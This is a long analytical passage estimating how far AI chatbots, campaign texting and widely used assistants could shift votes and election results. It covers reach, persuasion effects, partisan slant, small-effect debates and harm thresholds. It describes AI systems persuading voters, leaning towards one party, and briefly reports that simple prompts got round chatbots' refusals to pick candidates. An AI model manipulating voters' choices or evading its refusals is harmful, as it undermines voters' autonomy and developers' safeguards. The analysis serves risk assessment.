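The chatbot looks cheaper largely because Chen and colleagues cut the adverts' effect to 1% of its survey value and left the chatbot's at 100%. They acknowledge this and describe the calculation as a bounding exercise. If adverts kept 14% of their survey effect, the median expert's figure, they would cost about $7 per vote, far less than any chatbot method. Even with the 1% figure for adverts, the cheapest chatbot method would cost more than $100 per vote if the chatbot kept less than about half of its survey effect.

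It might well keep less than half. Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people recruited on Meta engaged less than people recruited on Prolific. The two Meta estimates also treat anyone who typed a single statement as fully persuadable, whereas the median participant in the survey experiments took four turns. Counting only conversations in which the user made at least two statements would raise the $53 estimate to about $73. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

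Its recruitment figures are more reliable, because they record what people did. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) had a conversation with at least two statements. On the study's assumptions, one conversation wins as many votes as a hundred views of a YouTube advert, but a campaign has to show its invitation to 113 people to get one conversation. Showing someone an invitation to chat therefore wins about as many votes as showing them a YouTube advert.

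The number of available people also limits each method. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so hiring all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advert to 130 million adults would yield an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues regarded this as a possible upper bound, because universities ran the advert and people respond more readily to them than to other organisations. They concluded that exposure was the limiting factor, and that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods. They expected this to change as more people used chatbots.

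### Campaigns that text voters

Campaigns that used AI to text voters in the 2026 American midterm elections also had conversations with only a small share of them. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says that it sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per hundred texts. The firm sells this service, and the ratio isn't exactly a response rate, because one person may receive several texts. But the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, reported a similar figure. It sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the AI.

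With the vote-switch effect and persistence from the worked example, Vector's 35,000 conversations would produce about 230 votes across all its clients. Parsi's 400 would produce fewer than three. If the effect were as large as Chen and colleagues assumed, with 5 points remaining at the election, the totals would be 1,750 and 20.

Some of these conversations may be unusually persuasive because they are long. Vector's partner told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, whereas the average conversation in the British experiments lasted nine minutes. The texts can also help a campaign in ways that the formula doesn't include. Parsi's team received a transcript and a score for each voter's sympathy with the campaign, and he used the scores to decide whom to phone himself.

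A campaign could raise its reach by texting more people, since the messages are automated. But if only 1.2% of recipients replied, its reach would be 1.2% of the electorate even if it texted every voter.

### Assistants that people already consult

While Parsi's campaign was trying to start conversations in West Virginia, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer there, spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes him going through the races and explaining his views on immigration. He started the conversation himself, so if ChatGPT had favoured one party, its slant would have reached him without any campaign having to find him or pay for his attention.

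About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Far fewer use them for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms. Two fifths of that group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote. The share using chatbots for midterm information was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. Since older Americans are more likely to vote, the share among actual voters was probably somewhat below 8%.

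Other surveys give much higher figures. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan organisation, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Someone who once used an AI tool to look up a polling station could count as a user in one survey but not in another, and such a search gives the AI little opportunity to change a vote.

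In Britain, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the May 2026 local elections, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). This figure is closer to the reach that the formula requires, because these voters had at least asked for advice. One in ten Dutch citizens said they planned to do the same in the 2025 parliamentary election, but planning to use a chatbot is weaker evidence of reach than having used one.

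Chatbots may reach a smaller share of undecided voters than of voters overall. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports on a May 2026 Change Research survey of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. In the survey, 15% of all voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but only 9% of undecided voters did. If undecided voters are the easiest to persuade, the 15% figure overstates chatbots' reach among the voters they are most likely to influence.

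Yale University researchers studied about 2,500 people in 35 states who used chatbots at least weekly, and 36% asked an assistant for help choosing a candidate, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Everyone in the study was a regular user taking part in an experiment about elections, so the 36% can't be used to estimate how much of the population asks for such help. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports Anthropic's finding that 0.51% of 250,000 conversations with Claude in October concerned elections or voting. But a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. If the average user had 20 conversations that month, and nobody had more than one of these conversations, about 10% of users would have had one.

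### How much an ordinary assistant persuades, and which way

We can learn little from the persuasion experiments about how far an assistant moves people when nobody has told it to persuade them. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 used a chatbot designed to explain where the parties stood on the issues they cared about. They learned a lot, but their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute similarly found that people gained about as much political knowledge from chatbots as from search engines (*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*). The vote-switch effect of a balanced assistant could therefore be close to zero. A slanted one might have an effect between that and the 2 points of an AI instructed to persuade.

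Assistants sometimes recommend a candidate as well as inform, and how often they do so depends heavily on the conversation. In the Yale study, when users asked for a choice without giving their views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study did not determine whether this advice changed anyone's vote.

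A Princeton audit conducted just before the same election had very different results. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how 160 people in five states sent a fixed set of questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The Yale participants could talk with the assistant as they liked over several turns, which may explain much of the difference. A measurement of an assistant's slant can also go out of date within days. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that when the Princeton researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election, ChatGPT named a better match, most often a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers to questions about whom the user should have voted for.

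Recommendations affect the outcome only if they favour one side overall. In the audit before the election, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations moved its answers slightly (0.10 standard deviations) towards the user's party. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans use it, these slants largely cancel out. The slants are also unlikely to make anyone switch sides, but they could make people more confident in their existing choice and more likely to vote.

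A slant towards the same party for every user would not cancel out in this way. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives some evidence of such a slant. It compares six chatbots' responses with party positions in the Swedish election, and only Grok's were tied between the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. It also cites a similar American study in which every model leaned towards the Democrats. But the slant isn't always to the left. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters, and its recommendations appeared to favour the far-right AfD over smaller parties such as the left-wing Die Linke.

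Assistants can also lean in opposite directions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which the research studio Convovo made models choose one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. Their effects would nearly cancel out if both had the same number of users and the same influence on them, but if one had most of the users, its slant would dominate. However, Convovo got these answers through the interface for software developers. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok initially declined to answer the same question, although Convovo's lead researcher said that simple prompts could get round the refusals.

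Campaigns are now trying to influence AI assistants. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a system that Run for Something built to track what chatbots tell voters about its candidates. One candidate in Colorado, whose race the chatbots didn't recognise, added profiles of himself and his opponents to the election website Ballotpedia. That mainly gave voters better information. But a campaign that managed to slant an assistant's answers in its favour would reach the assistant's users without recruiting anyone.

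### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The input that matters most is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values relative to its size. The table applies the formula to invented scenarios in an electorate of 10 million. Some of the reach figures come from the evidence above, and persistence is one third throughout.

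| Scenario | Reach | Vote-switch effect (points) | Net direction | Votes gained | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts every voter | 1.2% | 2 | 1 | 800 | 0.016 |
| Assistant argues for one side | 8% | 2 | 1 | 5,300 | 0.11 |
| Assistant favours one side slightly more often | 8% | 2 | 0.1 | 530 | 0.011 |
| Widely used assistant argues for one side | 40% | 2 | 1 | 26,700 | 0.53 |
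| Widely used assistant persuades only weakly | 40% | 0.2 | 1 | 2,700 | 0.053 |

Persistence makes the least difference. Even if every conversation took place on polling day and the whole effect survived, the totals would only triple. The vote-switch effect of an AI instructed to persuade varies more. The largest before-and-after gain in the American and Canadian experiments was about five times the smallest. Reach varies most, by a factor of more than 30 between the first and fourth rows.

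For a campaign, reach is the main uncertainty. Its conversations all favour its candidate, so their net direction is 1, and experiments give a rough idea of how persuasive they are. If a campaign got 10% of voters to talk with its model instead of 1.2%, its effect would grow about eightfold, even if the model were no more persuasive.

Even the lower estimates of an assistant's reach are several times that of a texting campaign. The larger unknowns are how much it persuades when nobody has told it to, and whether its influence favours one side. Convovo's results imply a net direction of 0.94 for GPT-6.1 Sol, if every answer that didn't name a Democrat named a Republican. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT before the election found two recommendations in 576 answers and a slight lean towards each user's own party, which is compatible with a net direction near zero. A developer would learn more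 about its assistant's effect on an election by measuring net direction in ordinary conversations than by estimating the 2 points more precisely.

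## Does multiplying a small effect by millions make it important?

Whether scale makes a small effect important depends on the harm. If an AI talks people out of getting a vaccine, each of them bears the risk, so the total damage grows with the number of people it reaches. In an election, the number of votes separating the candidates usually grows with the electorate, so the share of voters reached matters more than the number. A million persuasive conversations could decide a national election in Denmark but have little effect on one in India.

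For both kinds of harm, repeated conversations add up only if their effects last, and persuaders on opposite sides can cancel each other out. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about when small effects accumulate.

### The case for taking small effects seriously

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much skill matters when a major-league baseball player takes a single turn at bat. Batting averages, the share of turns that end in a hit, cluster around 0.270 with a standard deviation of about 0.025. The variance due to skill is therefore 0.025², or 0.000625. The total variance of a yes-or-no event with a probability of 0.27 is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197, so skill explains only 0.3% of the total. When Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to guess this percentage, the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

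Batting skill matters in baseball because players bat many times. A player who averages .320 gets one more hit in every ten turns than a player who averages .220, which is hard to notice in a single game. Over a season of about 550 turns, the difference is 55 hits. Abelson concluded that a tiny effect can be important if it accumulates, and he gave the persuasive effects of advertising as a possible example. But persuasion may not accumulate the way hits do, because people's opinions can change back within months.

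The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made a similar argument about disease in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, which distinguished between protecting the people at highest risk and controlling the causes of disease across a whole population. The population approach leads to the "prevention paradox", which Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes as a policy being excellent for the population while doing very little for any individual. If a change in diet cut everyone's yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 0.9%, nobody would notice the difference in their own life, but a country of 50 million would have 50,000 fewer heart attacks a year. Persuasion at scale could likewise harm a population even if its effect on each person were too small to notice.

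In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) imagine a political consultant choosing between two television adverts whose effectiveness differs by a correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this effect "very small" for a single event, but consider the choice "obviously consequential" if 30 million people will see the advert.

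The correlation of 0.05 in their example would be a very large effect in an election, although psychologists call it very small. Under a conversion that Funder and Ozer recommend, it means that the better advert would succeed with 52.5% of viewers and the worse one with 47.5%, a difference of 1.5 million people out of 30 million. The *Nature* commentary discussed earlier put the whole effect of a realistic political advert at less than one percentage point, which is less than a fifth of the 5-point difference between these two adverts.

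Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, went further and argued that small effects should be the norm in psychology. Complex behaviour probably has many causes, so each is likely to have only a small effect, and journals that demand large effects reward exaggerated ones. They also argued that small effects can have real consequences, especially when they accumulate over time and across many people. One of their examples was aspirin, whose correlation with avoiding a heart attack is only 0.03. According to Funder and Ozer, that correlation implied 85 fewer heart attacks in a sample of 10,845 people.

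### What the critics want to see

Other psychologists worried that this argument could make almost any effect seem important. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at the 48 works that had cited Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow by February 2022. They found that 31 cited the paper to argue that an effect was important, and none of the 31 considered why it might not be.

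Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, argued that anyone who claims an effect accumulates should provide evidence, or at least an argument that could be proved wrong. Their example was the Implicit Association Test, a timed test meant to reveal unconscious bias. Its supporters had claimed that the small biases it detects add up to large social consequences, but Primbs and colleagues said these supporters had neither shown this nor explained how it would happen.

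They also disputed the aspirin example by comparing it to bulletproof vests. A vest makes a great difference to someone who gets shot, but the correlation between wearing one and staying alive is tiny in a population where hardly anyone gets shot. Aspirin likewise has a small average effect because most people who take it would never have had a heart attack. Psychologists rarely study groups in which so few people could benefit, so a small average in their experiments is more likely to mean a small effect on everyone.

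Experiments on political persuasion probably fall in between. Many participants in the American presidential experiment had made up their minds long before, so the effect may have been small on average but larger for a few undecided people. The number of votes gained from the participants would be the same either way, but a campaign that could find undecided people would gain more votes per conversation.

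Anvari and colleagues want researchers to say what could make an effect larger or smaller outside the study. Repeating a message or passing it on to friends could increase its effect, but people may also get used to the message, resist it or drift back to their original view. The same request applies to people who dismiss small effects, so a developer who calls a 2-point effect negligible should explain why, just as a critic who calls it dangerous should.

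The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Funder and Ozer accept that small effects do not accumulate in all circumstances, and they name habituation as one reason. Primbs and colleagues accept that an intervention that saves hundreds of thousands of lives is not small in any reasonable sense. They mainly disagree about what to assume when nobody has measured whether an effect accumulates. A scientist can leave that question open, but someone deciding whether to release a model has to make an assumption, and a cautious one seems reasonable when the possible harm is severe.

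### Harms that add up person by person

For some harms, multiplying the effect by the number of people is the right calculation. Suppose one chatbot has a million users and lowers the share who intend to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points, while another has 100 million users and lowers it by 0.5 points. If people act on their intentions, the first chatbot would stop 20,000 people from getting vaccinated and the second would stop 500,000. A safety test that measured only the effect per conversation would wrongly rank the first chatbot as more harmful.

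In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) did this kind of calculation with real data. They combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links about vaccines affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. Each link's estimated impact depended on how persuasive it was and how many people saw it. In a talk about the work, Allen (2025) said it covered about 233 million American Facebook users.

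Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged Facebook content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much impact as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. It gives the example of an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination. The unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged posts, but far more people saw it (MIT Sloan, 2024). In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the unflagged content.

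The comparison between the two kinds of content is probably more reliable than the total of 3 million. People in an experiment pay more attention to a post than people scrolling through Facebook do, which could inflate both estimates but leave their ratio roughly right. The total also depends on an assumption about how many people act on their stated intentions.

So in principle, any effect on this kind of harm can matter if enough people are exposed to it. In practice, the number of people is limited, which limits the harm. If a chatbot caused one extra person in every 100,000 users to refuse a vaccine, there would be 100 extra refusals among 10 million users. Someone would still have to judge whether that was acceptable and compare it with the number of people the chatbot had persuaded to get vaccinated.

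### Votes and margins

An election works differently because the outcome depends on which side has more votes. In the earlier worked example, an AI talked with a million voters and changed the margin by about 13,300 votes. The number of votes cast determines how much that matters, as the table shows for electorates of three sizes.

| Votes cast | Share of voters reached | Change in margin (points) | Votes needed to overturn a 1-point lead, as a change in margin |
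|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 50% | 0.67 | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 10% | 0.13 | 100,000 |
| 150 million | 0.7% | 0.009 | 1.5 million |

If the AI reached 10% of voters in each electorate instead, the margin would change by 0.13 points in all three. Exposing more people to an effect can't always make it matter, because reach cannot exceed 100%. If an AI talked with every voter, but its vote-switch effect was only 0.05 points and a third of that lasted, the margin would change by about 0.03 points, whether the country had a million voters or a billion.

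Some elections are close enough for even that to matter. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, less than 0.01% of the votes cast there. Such results are rare, so a smaller effect is less likely to decide an election, but the chance never reaches zero. The chances also add up across elections. Suppose the margins in 1,000 races are spread evenly between a 20-point win for one party and a 20-point win for the other. An AI that moved each margin by 0.13 points towards the same party would change the winner in about three races.

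*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on small political effects and cites Bush's 537-vote margin. The experiment tested a message that Facebook put at the top of users' news feeds on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million adults saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

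Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had seen it. Together, these 340,000 people were 0.14% of the voting-age population.

These totals are less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Only about 1% of users were in the control group, and the standard error of the direct effect was 0.17 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points, or about 10,000 to 110,000 voters. But the estimate leaves out any effect on registered voters whose Facebook details didn't match the records. The larger, indirect figure also depends on how the researchers defined a close friend, and they say they chose the cut-off arbitrarily.

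The experiment also shows why a large number of extra votes might not change who wins. Facebook encouraged everyone to vote, regardless of party. If the additional 340,000 voters had split 52 to 48, one party would have gained a net 13,600 votes, or about 31 in each of the 435 House districts. If Facebook had instead shown the message only to one party's supporters and produced half as many extra votes, all for that party, the party would have gained about 390 votes per district.

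Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimated a smaller effect of 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44). But Facebook had more users by then, so the estimated number of people who voted as a direct result was larger, about 90,000. Another 180,000 people voted because of friends who had seen the message.

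Both experiments suggest that a message can influence people who never received it. The earlier formula for population effects omits this indirect influence, so it could underestimate a chatbot's total effect if people repeat the chatbot's arguments to their friends. But a Facebook banner that shows which of your friends have voted is designed to spread through friendships, and a private conversation about tax policy may not spread nearly as well.

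### What a year of conversations adds up to

People who use a chatbot regularly could hear its arguments many times. The effects of those conversations add up fully only if every conversation pushes in the same direction, none of the earlier effects fade, the person's views can still shift further that way, and nobody argues the other side in between.

Repeated persuasion adds up to much less when its effects fade. In this example, someone talks with a persuasive AI once a month, each conversation adds 2 attitude points, and one third of the total shift survives from each month to the next. By the second conversation, 0.67 points remain from the first, so the new total is 2.67. The total then rises to 2.89 and 2.96, and levels off at 3, where the person loses 2 points each month and gains 2 back. Without fading, 12 conversations would add up to 24 points.

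The limit is the effect of one conversation divided by the share lost between conversations, which here is 2 ÷ ⅔ = 3 points. More frequent conversations raise the limit because the effect has less time to fade between them. If the same person talked with the AI every week and the shift faded at the same monthly rate, the limit would be about 8 points.

This calculation assumes that the remaining effect keeps fading at the same rate. The persuasion experiments described earlier can't confirm that, because they followed up with participants only once. Perhaps most of the effect disappears within days and the rest is permanent. The table compares some possibilities, each with 2 points added per month.

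| What happens between conversations | Shift after 12 conversations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 24 points | None, except the end of the scale |
| Nine tenths of the total survives each month | 14.4 points | 20 points |
| One third of the total survives each month | 3.0 points | 3 points |
| One third of each conversation's effect becomes permanent | 9.3 points | None, except the end of the scale |

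The last two rows would look identical in an experiment with a single follow-up after a month, since 0.67 points remain in both. After a year, one shift is three times as large as the other. A second follow-up after three months would help to tell them apart, and would probably do more to settle this argument than a more precise estimate of the first month's effect.

Repetition can also stop working before the effect reaches any such limit. Someone who has heard an argument five times may have stopped listening. Anvari and colleagues describe an experiment by Stanley Milgram in which actors stood in the street looking up at an empty sky. Larger groups made more passers-by look up, but adding actors beyond five made little further difference. Each person also has only one vote, so once someone has decided to switch candidates, further conversations can't add to the vote count, though they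 can keep that person from switching back.

### Rival campaigns and a single widely used model

When campaigns on both sides use persuasive AI, much of the effect on the result cancels out. Suppose one campaign's model talks with 10% of voters and its opponent's talks with 8%. Both models have a vote-switch effect of 2 points, of which a third lasts. The first campaign gains 0.013 points of support overall, compared with 0.067 if its opponent had no model. The effects cancel out this way even if the campaigns reach different voters.

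Competition might also weaken each message because people have heard so many others. Jones and colleagues point out that reminders to vote usually work less well in presidential elections, when voters hear from more campaigns. Total campaign spending rose from about $4 billion in 2010 to about $7 billion in 2012. But after they adjusted the 2012 result to make it more comparable with 2010, the effect was 0.35 points, close to the original 0.39, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that a message can still work when voters hear many others, but every reminder to vote asks for the same thing, so the result doesn't show what happens when two persuaders contradict each other.

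A widely used assistant that leans one way is more worrying than a campaign's model, even if its lean is no stronger. If 1,000 human advisers each talk with the same number of voters and shift them by 2 points towards a party chosen by coin toss, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical overall shift is about 0.06 points. If one AI system replaces all the advisers and a single coin toss decides its lean, the overall shift is 2 points. Each voter's advice is no more slanted than before, but it now slants the same way for everyone. Factual errors follow the same pattern, since a thousand canvassers will misdescribe a candidate's tax plan in different ways, whereas a model may repeat one mistake to everybody.

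Having several assistants offers limited protection, because they may all lean the same way. With four assistants, this would happen one time in eight by chance alone, and probably more often in practice because developers train their models on similar text. In the American study mentioned earlier, every model leaned towards the Democrats.

When chatbots persuade people in opposite directions, the effects can cancel out in an election result but still harm individuals. If one chatbot talks someone out of a vaccine and another persuades someone else to get it, the first person is still unvaccinated.

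## How large a shift in a population would do serious harm?

If an AI talks with half of an electorate and a third of its effect lasts until polling day, a vote-switch effect of 3 percentage points is enough to overturn a 1-point lead, and 0.3 points is enough to overturn a 0.1-point lead. These figures come from working back from a harmful outcome to the effect per conversation that would produce it. This method works for any election, but the answer varies too much between elections to make a good general threshold. The chance that a shift will change the result is a better basis, but it has no natural cut-off either, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. People also disagree about whether persuasion does harm through its results or through its methods.

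### Working back from a margin

Running the earlier population formula in reverse, and allowing for the two votes by which each switch moves the margin, gives the effect that would overturn a lead:

*required vote-switch effect = margin ÷ (2 × reach × persistence × net direction)*

This worked example uses invented inputs. Persistence is one third, and net direction is 1 because the AI always argues for the runner-up. If the leader is 1 point ahead and the AI talks with 10% of voters, the required effect is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.1 × ⅓), or 15 points. If the AI talks with 50% of voters, the required effect falls to 3 points, or to 0.3 points if the lead is only 0.1 points.

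In the American and Canadian election experiments, the share choosing a candidate rose by 1.4 to 7.2 points after a conversation with an AI promoting that candidate. An effect of 15 points is about twice the largest of these, 3 points is within the range, and 0.3 points is far below it. If an assistant favours the runner-up only slightly, with a net direction of 0.1, the required effect rises from 3 points to 30. An AI with limited reach cannot overturn a large lead. Overturning a 10-point lead at 10% reach would take an effect of 150 points, and no effect can exceed 100.

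To reverse an election result, an AI has to influence twice as many people if it brings out non-voters instead of making voters switch sides. Keiko Fujimori won Peru's presidential runoff in June 2026 by 49,641 votes. An AI would have had to make 24,821 of her voters switch to her opponent, or bring out 49,642 extra voters for her opponent, to reverse that result. Andina's *ONPE* (2026) reports that more than 7.6 million eligible Peruvians didn't vote, so the extra voters would have been about 0.65% of the non-voters.

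### Close elections and the closest one

Several recent elections were as close as those in the worked example. HPPR's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) reports that Cindy Holscher won the Kansas governorship by 11,100 votes, with 1.119 million people voting. In Minnesota's 1st congressional district, Jake Johnson led by 317 votes out of about 326,000, according to the unofficial recount totals in The Rio Times' *Minnesota Recount Flips a US House Seat* (2026). KEYT reported that Nasry Asfura won the Honduran presidency in 2025 by 0.74 percentage points. Scott Colom led Mississippi's 2026 Senate race by 4,669 votes out of 962,237 counted when the Associated Press called it for him.

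The table shows the vote-switch effect that would have overturned each result, with persistence of one third and every conversation favouring the runner-up.

| Election | Margin in votes | Margin in points | Effect needed at 10% reach | Effect needed at 50% reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas governor, 2026 | 11,100 | 0.99 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Honduran president, 2025 | – | 0.74 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Mississippi senator, 2026 (when called) | 4,669 | 0.49 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
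| Peruvian president, 2026 | 49,641 | 0.27 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Minnesota's 1st district, 2026 | 317 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| US president in Florida, 2000 | 537 | under 0.01 | under 0.15 | under 0.03 |

An AI with a 2-point effect and 10% reach could have reversed the results in Minnesota and Florida. At 50% reach, it could also have reversed those in Mississippi and Peru, but not those in Honduras or Kansas.

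Counting errors are too small to hide shifts of this size. Audits in Kansas changed the totals in the three closest statewide races by fewer than 100 votes, and the hand recount in Minnesota cut Johnson's lead by seven votes. According to AP, only three of about 40 statewide recounts since 2000 changed the winner, and all three had margins in the hundreds of votes.

If the threshold is based on the closest race on record, an AI below it couldn't have changed any of those races. But the threshold then gets stricter as the record grows, even though the AI has become no more dangerous. The United States elects 435 members of the House every two years, so at least one race will nearly always be extremely close. If the margins are spread evenly between a 20-point win for one party and a 20-point win for the other, the closest will typically be about 0.05 points, which gives a threshold of 0.14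 points at 50% reach. Over ten elections, the closest margin will typically be about 0.005 points, and the threshold falls to 0.014 points.

The closest race may also have limited consequences. NPR's *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi Senate race* (2026) calls Colom's victory the closest Senate race in the country, but his win only enlarged a majority the Democrats had already secured. When Johnson's House race went to a recount, the Democrats had already won 257 seats, with 218 needed for control (The Rio Times, *Recounts Loom in Three Tight US House Races*, 2026). The results still mattered to the people the winners represent, but neither race decided who controlled Congress.

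In a close race, almost anything that moved votes can look decisive. Asfura's opponents said a last-minute endorsement by Donald Trump had swung the Honduran election, according to OPB's *Trump-backed candidate Nasry Asfura declared winner of Honduras’ presidential vote* (2025). NPR's account of the Mississippi race describes a surge in Black turnout, late visits by national politicians and a viral advert mocking the senator's remarks about beef prices. Any of these could have moved the vote by half a point. If the threshold for serious harm were the shift needed to decide such a race, it would also count a humorous campaign advert as seriously harmful.

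### The chance of changing a result

A developer has to set a threshold before anyone knows the margins, so it makes more sense to estimate how likely a shift is to change the winner. Political scientists have long made this kind of estimate for a single vote. In a US presidential election, a vote is decisive if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. Using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probability that a state would be necessary by the probability that it would be tied if it were necessary. In the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, including New Mexico and Virginia, the chance of a vote being decisive was about 1 in 10 million. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* gives a similar figure for close national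 elections such as the one in 1992.

The chance that a small shift changes who wins an election grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes shifted. On the 2008 figures, an AI that changed the margin in New Mexico by 10,000 votes would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing who became president.

The same reasoning works for a simpler election. Suppose the possible margins follow a bell curve centered on a tie, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The curve's height at zero is 0.4 ÷ 5, so each point of margin near zero has a probability of about 8%. An AI that shifts the margin by 0.13 points, as in the earlier worked example, changes the winner only if the other side would have won by less than that. The probability of this is 0.13 × 8%, or about 1%.

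The exact shape of the curve hardly matters in a race expected to be this close. A forecaster who publishes as pakremp applied the method to the 2016 presidential election using a curve that gives more weight to extreme results, but for the same scale, that curve is only 6% lower at zero.

The chance of changing the winner rises smoothly with the shift, from 1% for a shift of 0.13 points to 2% for 0.26 points, 4% for half a point and 8% for a full point. No threshold separates harmless shifts from dangerous ones, so a cut-off has to come from a decision about how much risk is acceptable. The formula then converts that level of risk into an effect per conversation, as the table shows for persistence of one third and a net direction of 1.

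| Accepted chance of changing the winner | Shift in margin (points) | Vote-switch effect at 10% reach | Vote-switch effect at 50% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.27 | 19 | 3.8 |

If the accepted risk of changing a race's winner is 1%, a 2-point effect is just over the limit at 10% reach and five times the limit at 50% reach. Whoever sets the limit also has to specify how many races the accepted risk covers, because the same assistant talks with voters in all of them. If 70 independent races each have a 1% chance of a changed winner, the chance that at least one changes is about 50%.

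The standard deviation of 5 points and the expected tie describe a competitive race, but most races aren't competitive. In Arizona's nine House races in 2024, the margins ranged from 2.5 to 44 points, with a median of 13. These figures come from official totals in *Statistics of the Presidential and Congressional Election of November 5, 2024* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). If forecasters expect a 13-point win and the standard deviation is still 5 points, a shift of 0.13 points has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of changing the winner.

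Forecasts can be badly wrong, though. The Republican who lost Minnesota's 1st district by 317 votes had won it by 17 points two years earlier (FOX 9, *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District*, 2026). The Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive races are, still rated Mississippi "Likely Republican" on election night. A developer who counted only the officially competitive races would have missed both races.

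Some countries also have closer elections than the bell curve above implies. Infobae's *La Presidencia del Perú volvió a definirse* (2026) gives the margins in Peru's last three presidential runoffs as 0.24, 0.25 and 0.27 points. If the standard deviation there were 5 points, the chance of three such close results in a row would be less than 1 in 10,000. Choosing Peru after seeing its results also favors close races, but three consecutive results are better evidence than one. If the standard deviation there were 1 point, a shift of 0.13 points would change the winner about 5% of the time. A model sold worldwide may therefore need a stricter limit in some countries than in others.

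The chance that a shift changes the winner understates the political risk, because a shift can matter even when the winner stays the same. Gelman (2016) points out that the size of a victory affects how people see its legitimacy and the winner's mandate. Legislatures also have important thresholds other than a simple majority. In Kansas, Democrats gained 20 seats in the state House and stayed in the minority, but Republicans lost the two-thirds majority that had let them override the governor's vetoes.

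### Refused vaccines and lost money

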